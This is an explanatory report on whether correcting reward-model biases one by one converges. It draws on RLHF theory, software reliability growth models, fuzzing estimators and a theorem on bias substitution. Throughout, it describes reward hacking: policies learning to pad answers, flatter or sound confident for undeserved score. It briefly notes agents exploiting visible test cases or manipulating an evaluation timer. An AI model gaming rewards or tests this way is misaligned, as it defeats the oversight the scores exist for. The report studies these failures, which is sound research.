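# Does fixing reward-model biases one by one converge?

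## Reward models, their biases and the patch loop

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to train a separate language model, the policy, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

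Many reward models are biased towards length, a confident tone, neat lists or flattery, whether or not these make an answer better, and a policy trained on their scores learns the same biases. The usual remedy is to correct the reward model for each bias when somebody notices it, then continue training until somebody notices the next one. It is unclear whether this eventually produces a reward model that withstands heavy optimisation, or only an ever longer list of corrections.

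### From pairs of answers to a score

The raw material is a set of pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge has marked as better. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) averaged over all pairs. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing.

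The loss doesn't measure quality either. Any feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones can lower the loss, and the network cannot distinguish the reason for a choice from something that merely accompanied it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, people had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, but training can pick up even a slight preference if it is consistent.

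### Optimising the policy

With the reward model in place, developers adjust the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers y. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from π₀, the policy before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on.

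This problem has an exact solution, on which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Because r is in the exponent, half a point of undeserved score at β = 0.1 makes an answer about 150 times as likely as before, relative to an equally good answer without the bonus.

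Best-of-N selection applies the same pressure more simply, by sampling N answers from the unchanged policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Its KL distance from the starting policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) for N = 1,000.

### Padding, bias and reward hacking

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the example question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" A plain answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version makes the same three points in about four times as many words, with "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles and a mention of cortisol. If the reward model scores the padded answer higher, length is acting as a bias, meaning a feature that raises or lowers the score without a matching change in true quality.

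A reward model's strong preference is not necessarily a bias, so somebody has to find out what people want before correcting it. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the list-formatted version of an answer in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version in 60.1%. But people liked the lists too, and the models' preferences differed from theirs in only about 15% of those cases, compared with more than 50% for vagueness and jargon.

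A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the policy trained on it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for long-form question answering, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained; the rest came from writing longer answers. The remaining share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on a dataset of technical questions. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since longer answers can hold more information, and simulated judges rated a policy trained only on a crude length target almost as highly as one trained on the reward model. However, those judges may have favoured length themselves.

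Reward hacking occurs when the policy's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) more strictly requires that the score correlate with the true reward on the answers of some base policy, and that optimising the score then leave true reward lower than under that policy. The first condition excludes scores that never tracked the true reward. The term also covers agents that exploit visible test cases or manipulate an evaluation timer (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026), but those agents exploit a program rather than a learned score.

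True reward can't be measured directly, so experiments use a benchmark, human judges or a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, replaced the human judge and labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/2b, and further optimisation lowers it.

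### The patch loop

The piecemeal remedy has five steps.

1. Find. Somebody reads high-scoring answers and notices something odd, or a program searches for features that move the score.
2. Name. The oddity becomes a defined feature that one can measure or produce on demand, such as length in tokens.
3. Patch. Developers change the reward model, or the score it returns, so that this feature no longer counts.
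4. Test. They score a fixed set of answers to see whether the bias has gone and whether general accuracy has held.
5. Retrain. They optimise the policy against the patched reward model, and the search begins again on its new answers.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the first four steps in one system that needs no preset list. A language model proposes features that might explain why one of two answers scored higher. The system then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Even after training on this feedback, the language model was wrong more often than right, with 38% to 48% of its proposals passing both checks, depending on the models involved. Features that pass and look irrelevant to quality become candidates for a patch.

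A patch corrects only the bias it names, and the number of named biases depends partly on who draws up the list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The second list omits vagueness and jargon, and it separates length from verbosity, which the first treats as one bias.

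Three kinds of patch are in common use. The first adds training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate a bias, then trained the reward model further on pairs that marked the rewritten version as worse. The second adds a penalty to the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple one that subtracts a fixed number of points for every hundred tokens. The third changes the model's internal activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) averaged the network's activations over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that encodes length, and subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the network computed its score.

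In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) study a cycle in which the latest policy writes new answers, a judge compares them, and developers retrain the reward model and then the policy. This is not a patch loop in this report's sense, because developers don't identify a specific bias at any step. But developers use both cycles because an optimised policy writes answers unlike those in the original training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate when scoring them.

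### The comparison with software

Finding defects one at a time and fixing them is how programmers have always worked, and the vocabulary carries over easily.

| Reward models | Software | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fault | A defect that shows only on some inputs |
| Patch | Fix | A change aimed at one known defect |
| Reward benchmark | Regression suite | A stored set of tests, rerun after each change |
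| Policy | User | The source of the inputs that expose defects |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Software users run into faults by accident and gain nothing from a crash, but training pushes a policy towards the reward model's faults. When the policy happens to produce a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, it gets a higher score, and training makes that kind of answer more frequent.

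Software security is a closer match than ordinary software use, because attackers also search for faults. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that gives each patched program to an automated attacker, which tries to bypass the patch. The system adds each successful attack to the set that the next patch must stop. It stops when the attacker finds no further bypass within the budget, which does not prove that none exists.

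### Three meanings of "converges"

Whether the patch loop converges depends on what one asks of it. There are three candidates, and they can come apart.

1. List convergence: the list of known biases stops growing.
2. Reliability convergence: the failure rate under a fixed pattern of use tends to zero.
3. Optimisation convergence: a policy optimised up to a stated budget keeps gaining true quality.

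The third definition needs a budget. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward, and if he is right, no process could meet a definition that required quality to rise forever. In the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, quality peaks at a distance of a/2b, so optimisation convergence up to a distance D means that a/2b is at least D. The budget must also be tied to a particular optimisation method, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-N for a similar effect, so a figure in nats means little on its own.

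List and reliability convergence can both hold while optimisation convergence fails. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers from the starting policy is bad but scores above every good answer. Best-of-N with N = 1,000 then returns a bad answer 63% of the time. Now suppose that several rounds of patching correct the scores of nine-tenths of these answers. The failure rate falls to one in 10,000, and more rounds might bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The tester's list of biases may well have stopped growing too, since the remaining failures are too rare to find by random sampling. But best-of-N with N = 10,000 again returns a bad answer 63% of the time, and the larger N adds only 2.3 nats of optimisation. Each tenfold improvement in reliability therefore allows only that much more optimisation before bad answers are returned as often as before.

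A patch can also fail because optimisation changes the answers that the reward model scores. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which developers test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers that a policy writes after optimisation. A patch that estimates the effect of length on the audit distribution and subtracts it will show zero effect there, by construction. Length may relate differently to the score in the optimised policy's answers, so the effect may return. Optimisation pressure may also shift to another bias (bias substitution), or the patch may have removed useful signal along with the bias (overcorrection).

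The list of biases can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as an exhausted search budget or a search limited to a fixed set of attributes.

A growing list of exploits doesn't prove that the loop is failing, either. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an adversary that attacks rubrics (written scoring criteria used in place of a reward model) and attacks them again after each repair. In 247 of 293 first-round cases, it found a new exploit in the repaired rubric. Yet over successive repairs, the exploits' average lead over an honest answer shrank from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalised scale. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a less encouraging pattern, in which models exploited simulated social rules while patches closed the loopholes. New loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds,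 and many patches blocked only the visible wording of an exploit, so the same mechanism returned in a subtler form. A count of exploits would look much the same in both studies, so distinguishing them requires measuring how much each new exploit gains.

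## Models of when finding and fixing faults comes to an end

Software engineers have been trying to predict the end of debugging since the early 1970s. Their main tools are reliability growth models, which use the record of past failures (wrong results produced by faults) to estimate how many faults remain or how soon the next failure will come. Whether debugging ends in these models depends on a few assumptions that one can also check for reward models.

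### A finite stock or an endless supply

One of the simplest models comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. A program starts with a faults, all equally easy to find. Testers find them at a rate proportional to the number left, remove each one at once and introduce no new ones. If m(t) is the expected number found by time t, then

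dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here b is the rate at which testers come across any given fault. The expected number of faults found rises towards a and flattens. The expected number left is a·e^(−bt), which halves every 0.69/b units of time, so debugging effectively ends once this number is well below one.

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve with no ceiling:

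m(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, and θ sets how much each fix helps. The difference between the models is easiest to see in a program that fails ten times a week at first. With a = 100 and b = 0.1 in the Goel–Okumoto model, each fix removes 0.1 failures per week, so 100 fixes bring the rate to zero. With θ = 0.01 in the Musa–Okumoto model, each fix removes about 1% of whatever rate is left, which never reaches zero.

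| Week | Faults found, Goel–Okumoto | Faults found, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 |
| 10 | 63 | 69 |
| 30 | 95 | 139 |
| 100 | 100 | 240 |

After ten weeks the two curves differ by six faults, which is less than the random variation of about eight either way in a count of this size, so a tester with ten weeks of data could not tell which model was right. Yet 37 faults remain under the first model, and there is no limit to how many will turn up under the second. A discovery curve that has begun to flatten is therefore weak evidence that the search is nearly over, for both software faults and reward-model biases.

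### Faults of unequal size

The least realistic part of the Goel–Okumoto model is that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that fault i causes failures at its own rate rᵢ. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−rᵢt), and if it survives, it adds rᵢ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after t hours is then

λ(t) = Σ rᵢ · e^(−rᵢt)

After testing for time t, the faults that add most to the expected failure rate are those with a failure rate of r = 1/t, because testers find more frequent faults sooner and rarer ones cause few failures. Each of these worst-case faults adds 1/(e·t) on average, so N faults together can add at most N/(e·t). Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. Calculating it requires an estimate of N but no failure data. The bound applies to the average,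 though. A worst-case fault has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it does, its failure rate is 2.7 times its average contribution.

A wide spread of failure rates produces a slow decline. One example has 60 faults, ten at each of six rates, from 1 failure per hour down to 0.00001 in tenfold steps. The last column shows 60 faults that all have a rate of 0.01 per hour.

| Hours of testing | Faults found, spread rates | Failures per hour, spread rates | Failures per hour, equal rates |
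|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.047 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.0047 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 0.00046 | practically zero |

If all faults cause failures at the same rate, the program's failure rate falls sharply after a few hundred hours of testing. If the faults' rates vary widely, making the program ten times as reliable takes ten times as much testing.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball derive this decline for large systems in general. The failure rate stays close to k/t over a wide range of testing times t, where k is a constant smaller than the initial number of faults. A program that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least about that much testing. The spread of failure rates this requires is plausible for ordinary software. Bishop and Bloomfield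 argue in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that the structure of programs naturally leads to failure rates whose logarithms roughly follow a bell curve.

In the example, each tenfold increase in testing finds ten more faults. This is the shape of the Musa–Okumoto curve, even though the stock of faults is finite. A logarithmic discovery curve therefore doesn't prove that the stock is endless, just as early flattening doesn't prove that it is nearly exhausted. The example also shows reliability convergence without list convergence, because the failure rate falls steadily towards zero while the list of faults keeps growing for as long as anyone is likely to test.

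A second result, which Brady and colleagues call Murphy's law, is that debugging removes the fewest faults consistent with the tests the program has passed, and so leaves the most faults for a later change of use to trigger. In their experience, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester given the same program often finds important faults quickly. The first team's failure rate therefore depends on its tests as well as on the program.

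### Fixes that create faults

So far every fix has worked. If each fix creates p new faults on average, fixing N faults leaves N·p new ones, fixing those leaves N·p², and so on. For p below 1, the total number of fixes is

N + Np + Np² + … = N/(1 − p)

With N = 40 initial faults and an average of p = 0.25 new faults per fix, clearing them all takes about 53 fixes on average. With p = 0.9, it takes 400. If every fix creates exactly one new fault, the work never ends. Above p = 1, the backlog grows on average, and it can be cleared only if, by luck, early fixes create few new faults. At p = 1.1, if the number of new faults per fix follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for random counts), the chance of ever clearing 40 faults is about 0.04%.

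It is hard to tell whether a project's p, the number of new faults per fix, is below 1. A team that has made 100 fixes and found 90 new faults would estimate p at 0.9, but chance alone moves such a count by about ten. The data fit p = 1 nearly as well, so the forecast could be either a few hundred more fixes or no end.

Imperfect repair does little harm when repairs remove far more faults than they introduce. Brady and colleagues consider a version in which each failure leads to the removal of 0.85 faults on average instead of one, and the failure rate still declines roughly as 1/t. They add that automated tests let developers quickly remove any new faults in the parts already tested. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, consider delayed repair, where a fault causes d failures before somebody corrects it. Their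 bound becomes N·d/(e·t), so the program needs d times as much testing to reach the same bound.

The condition p < 1 depends only on the number of faults, not on how harmful they are. Suppose each fix creates two new faults, each a quarter as harmful as the one it removed. The number of faults doubles with every generation, but the total harm halves. The reverse is also possible, with fewer but more harmful faults in each generation. A more useful measure for a patch loop is how much undeserved score a patch creates for each point it removes. The repaired rubrics in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* fit the first pattern, since new exploits kept appearing but gained less and less.

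### Estimating what the next test will find

A tester usually knows neither N nor the individual failure rates. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rain forest has to estimate how many species the sample has missed. Random testing poses the same problem, with test inputs in place of insects and distinct program behaviours in place of species.

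The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new species of fault is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. Any of the n tests could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new species only if no other test had shown the same one. This is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests.

Böhme applied this to a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, running on a widely used image library. The species were paths through the library's code. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate fell to one new path per 1.3 million inputs. The fuzzer had caused no crashes. Since an input that crashes the library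 in a new way also counts as a new path, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered species as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. Its estimates were less stable. The estimate from Böhme's twelve-hour figures was about 6,370 paths in total, but after a week of fuzzing it was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392.

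The Good–Turing estimate requires every test to come from the same distribution. Böhme's fuzzer, like most modern ones, deliberately violates this requirement. It keeps inputs that reach new code and makes small changes to them, so each discovery makes further discoveries nearby more likely. Ten minutes into the run, a forecast from past data predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of program statements by the fifteenth minute. It had actually covered 83.3% by then, because it had reached a new region of the code.

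Such adaptive searches can make a program look much safer than it is. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) finds that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too early. The corrected estimators also have large errors. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compares three of them on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program, and the other two were typically about 30 and 70 times too high.

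Lee and Böhme also address discoveries that come in groups. In their illustration, the hundredth test enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches about a thousand new blocks of code at once. The number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such block, which gives 3 out of 100.

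Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, reduce the effect of adaptation by splitting a run into short stretches, within which the distribution changes little, and shuffling the tests in each. The estimated discovery rate then falls roughly in a straight line on log-log axes, as a k/t decline would. Extending that line cut the forecasting error at least tenfold on four of five programs. It is still unknown whether ordinary estimates become reliable after some point in a run. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose to test one candidate, the moment when f₁ equals f₂.

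### What testing alone cannot show

Even perfect estimators would not make very low failure rates measurable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure, which is too little data for a confident estimate.

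Growth models, which extrapolate from the faults already found, do not avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied them to records from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, but unevenly, with one fix cutting the rate about fortyfold and the next by only a fifth. A straight-line fit to the logarithms implied that each fix divides the rate by about four, so the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

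Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief on evidence. As Bishop and Bloomfield report the result, a tester who initially considers all failure rates equally likely, and then sees T₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another t hours without one at T₀/(T₀ + t). A year without failure therefore justifies assuming only a 50% chance of a second failure-free year. Stronger claims need evidence from outside the test, such as a good reason to think that the program has no faults. If the probability that it has none is 90%, the chance that it ever fails is at most 10%.

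The arithmetic of testing flight-control systems also applies to reward models, though at a smaller scale, because reward models don't need to be as reliable on ordinary answers. If n randomly sampled answers include no bad answer with a high score, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore requires judging about three million answers correctly, and even that rate can be too high once answers are optimised against the reward model.

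### How far the assumptions hold for reward models

Bishop and Bloomfield list four assumptions behind their bound: the pattern of use stays fixed, removing one fault leaves the others' failure rates unchanged, no two faults cause failures on the same input, and someone detects and corrects every failure immediately. Calculating the bound also requires a value for the number of faults. These conditions hold approximately for many programs, but much less so for reward models.

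Reward-model biases are harder to count than software faults. A software fault usually has a location in the code, whereas a preference for length affects every answer's score a little, so the tester has to decide how much undeserved score counts as a failure. The number of biases also depends on how finely the tester names them. Suppose that 1,000 sampled answers include 20 that the reward model clearly overrates. If a tester sorts them into five kinds with four examples each, no kind appears exactly once (f₁ = 0), and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new discovery is zero. If another tester describes the same 20 answers so precisely that each is its own kind, f₁ = 20 and the estimate is 2%.

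Faults are also harder to detect in a reward model. Böhme's setup included a tool that made the image library crash on memory errors, so nobody had to judge the output. An overrated answer counts as a failure only if a human or another model recognises that it is overrated. If that judge also overrates confident prose, the bias remains however much testing is done, and d, the number of failures before a correction in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, has no upper limit.

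Fixing one bias may also change how often the others cause failures. In the bound N/(e·t), t includes all testing since the beginning, because a fix to one part of a program normally leaves the rest alone. But training a reward model further on new pairs changes weights that affect the scores of all answers. If each retraining completely redrew the failure rates, only the tests since the last retraining would count, and the bound would stop falling. With 60 faults and 1,000 hours of testing per round, it would stay at 0.022 failures per hour however many rounds were run. Real retraining is less drastic, and a regression suite can check whether known biases have returned, but the risk of these changes is still a reason to prefer narrow patches where they work. For example, subtracting a penalty from the score changes it in a known way, so developers can recalculate most of their earlier test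 scores.

### Why the worst remaining fault matters most

The assumption of fixed use fails most seriously, because a policy changes its answers in response to the scores. By the exact solution given earlier, optimisation multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(r/β) before rescaling. Suppose that bad answers of some kind make up a share q of the starting policy's output and score Δ points above all other answers, which score equally. After optimisation, their weight relative to the rest is about

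q · e^(Δ/β)

Two hypothetical reward models differ in their residual faults. The first has 1,000 faults, each of which affects one answer in a million and adds half a point to the score. The second has one fault, which also affects one answer in a million but adds two points. The first misscores 1,000 times as many of the starting policy's answers as the second. After optimisation at β = 0.1, however, about 13% of answers are bad under the first, compared with 99.8% under the second.

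In software, the expected failure rate is a sum in which each fault counts in proportion to how often users meet it. With a reward model, a fault's weight also grows exponentially with the undeserved score it adds, so one large fault can outweigh any number of small ones. More testing helps only slowly. At β = 0.1, a fault that affects one answer in a million accounts for more than half of the output once it adds about 1.4 points. A fault that affects one in a billion has to add about 2.1 points to do the same. A thousand times more testing therefore protects against only 0.7 more points of undeserved score.

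Independence fails for a related reason. Suppose the second reward model has another fault, equally rare, that adds 1.8 points. The two-point fault now accounts for 88% of the optimised policy's answers and the 1.8-point fault for 12%. If developers remove the two-point fault perfectly and train again from the same starting policy, the 1.8-point fault's share rises from 12% to more than 98%, even though the repair changed nothing else in the reward model. In a program, by contrast, fixing the more frequent of two independent faults does not change the other's failure rate.

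These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so a run that samples a million answers will probably never encounter a fault that appears once in a billion. This gives some protection against isolated faults, but much less against faults that the policy can approach through small changes that each raise the score slightly, such as gradually writing longer answers.

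The same pressure also makes the policy useful for finding faults. Random sampling finds faults in order of frequency, but an optimised policy shows those with the largest q·e^(Δ/β), which do the most damage at that setting. Retraining the policy and reading its answers in every round is therefore a better way to search than testing only a fixed set. What it finds still depends on how hard the policy was optimised. A fault that affects one answer in a billion and adds 1.5 points appears in about 0.3% of answers at β = 0.1, where a reader could easily miss it, but in nearly all of them at β = 0.05.

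## What can be proved about removing one bias from a reward

In the calculations so far, no answer had more than one fault. But an answer can be long, confident and flattering at once, so removing the reward for one of these features can change how much a policy's answers show the others. Lamparth and colleagues work out when this happens and which measurements would reveal it.

### Estimating and subtracting a bias

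The analysis starts with a list of measurable features of an answer, φ₁ to φ_K, such as its length or how confident it sounds. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the average true reward among answers to the same prompt that match on all the other features.

To find out how much a reward model r relies on each feature, developers can approximate its scores on the audit distribution by a weighted sum,

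r ≈ g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K

choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error. The weight gᵢ is the linear reliance of r on feature i. In matrix form, with Φ for the vector of features and averages taken over the audit answers, g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr].

The projection patch subtracts the estimated contribution of one feature:

Mᵢ(r) = r − gᵢφᵢ

If each standard deviation of length is worth one point, the patch subtracts two points from an answer two standard deviations longer than average. By construction, repeating the fit on the patched scores then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

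### A two-feature example

Suppose the starting policy's answers vary in length and confidence. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. The reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.8 per standard deviation of confidence, and β is 1.

With bell curves and a linear reward, optimisation to the exact solution given earlier moves the averages but leaves the spread and the correlation alone. The averages move by

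shift = Σw/β

where w is the list of reward weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Before the patch, length therefore shifts by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and confidence by −0.5 × 1 + 0.8 = 0.3. Setting the length weight to zero changes both.

| | Length weight | Confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
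| After the patch | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

After the patch, the optimised policy's answers are much more confident. They are also shorter than the starting policy's, although the patched reward does not depend on length. The repair still looks clean in an audit of the reward model, because the audit covers only the two weight columns, where the length weight is zero and the confidence weight is unchanged.

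The patch left the reward for confidence unchanged, but it removed the reward for length, which had partly cancelled the reward for confidence. Long answers tended to be less confident, so rewarding length had indirectly penalised confidence.

The direction of the effect depends on the starting policy. If the correlation is +0.5 instead, the same patch on the same reward model reduces both biases. The shift in length falls from 1.4 to 0.4, and the shift in confidence falls from 1.3 to 0.8.

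In this simple setting, the patch loop converges. A second patch sets the confidence weight to zero, so optimizing the reward no longer pushes the policy in either direction. Lamparth and colleagues note that, for projections of a fixed linear reward, patching features one after another gives the same result as patching them together. This may not hold if developers retrain the reward model between patches, combine different kinds of patch or use non-linear ones. The example also assumes that the list of features is complete.

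### Possible outcomes of a patch

Lamparth and colleagues classify a patch by comparing two policies optimised from the same starting policy with the same β, one against the original reward and one against the patched reward. They check whether the two policies differ in average true reward, and whether they differ in the average of any spurious feature other than the patched one.

| True quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
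|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They classify their own length-penalty training run, described later, as harmful substitution.

Overcorrection can happen because the patch subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. Developers can tell which by applying different fractions of the patch, from zero to one. If some fraction gives better answers than no patch, the full patch was too strong. If none does, the patch removed useful information.

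Contaminated success would be enough for optimisation convergence, which requires only that true quality keeps rising. A loop could succeed through a series of such patches, each changing the policy's mix of biases but improving its answers. However, the new bias may be harder to remove than the old one.

### Why an audit cannot identify the outcome

The first theorem concerns any score B that depends only on the original reward r, the patched reward Mᵢ(r), the true reward R and the features Φ, all measured on the audit distribution. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates, linear reliance and correlation with the true reward. For any β > 0, there are four starting policies for which

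- r, Mᵢ, R, Φ and the audit distribution are identical, so every such score B is identical too, but
- the same patch leads to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection respectively.

Giving the auditor perfect knowledge of the true reward doesn't help, because it is the same in all four cases.

The proof is an example with three features: length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds all three with equal weight. The features are uncorrelated in the audit answers, and the patch removes length from the reward model. By the shift formula, confidence and quality each change by −1/β times their own correlation with length in the starting policy's answers. The table below uses a variant of this example with β = 1. A fifth starting policy, for which the patch has no effect, also fits the proof.

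| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The table uses a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, but Lamparth and colleagues use +0.5, so their policies become less confident after the patch. This is still substitution under their definition, which includes changes in either direction. The proof also holds for −0.5, the more worrying case, in which the patch makes another bias worse.

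In the table, quality falls whenever the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, because rewarding length had then also favored quality. The rise in confidence does not contribute to the loss, since confidence is assumed not to affect true reward. "Harmful substitution" here describes a fall in quality and a rise in confidence that both result from the same patch, with neither causing the other.

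Part of the loss also comes from comparing policies at the same β, because removing part of a reward often weakens optimisation. In the harmful-substitution row, the patched policy moves 1 nat from its start instead of 1.25. If developers lower its β until it also moves 1.25 nats, the loss of quality shrinks from 0.25 to 0.13. With the original +0.5 correlation, the same adjustment turns the loss into a gain of 0.25. Before concluding that a patch has failed, developers should compare the two policies at equal KL distance as well as at equal β.

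The theorem is an existence result. It shows that failure is possible despite a good audit score, not that every patch, or even most patches, will fail. It applies mainly to public benchmarks, which give a reward model one score regardless of the policy developers will train with it.

Developers who audit their own reward model can do better, because the proof applies only when the audit answers do not come from the starting policy. If they sample answers from that policy and know β, they can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would produce, without having to train it. This is practical only for mild optimisation. In the two-feature example at β = 1, weighting 10,000 answers gives about the same precision as 4,300 answers from the optimised policy. At β = 0.1, matching the precision of a single answer from the optimised policy would take more than 10³⁶ answers,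 because the optimised policy produces answers that the starting policy practically never does.

### Other ways an audit can mislead

The choice of audit answers affects the patch. A real reward model isn't linear in length, so its estimated reliance on length depends on which lengths the audit covers. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a reward that includes both length and its square. If the audit answers are of average length, the estimated length weight is 1, and subtracting it causes harmful substitution. If they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the estimate is −1.4, because this reward falls with length among very short answers. Subtracting that negative weight adds a bonus for length, resulting in a contaminated success. The reward model and the starting policy are the same in both cases.

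Pooling answers to different prompts can distort the estimate too. Training compares answers to the same prompt, but a pooled fit also reflects differences between prompts. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, for example, the fit may understate how much length raises the score among answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average before fitting.

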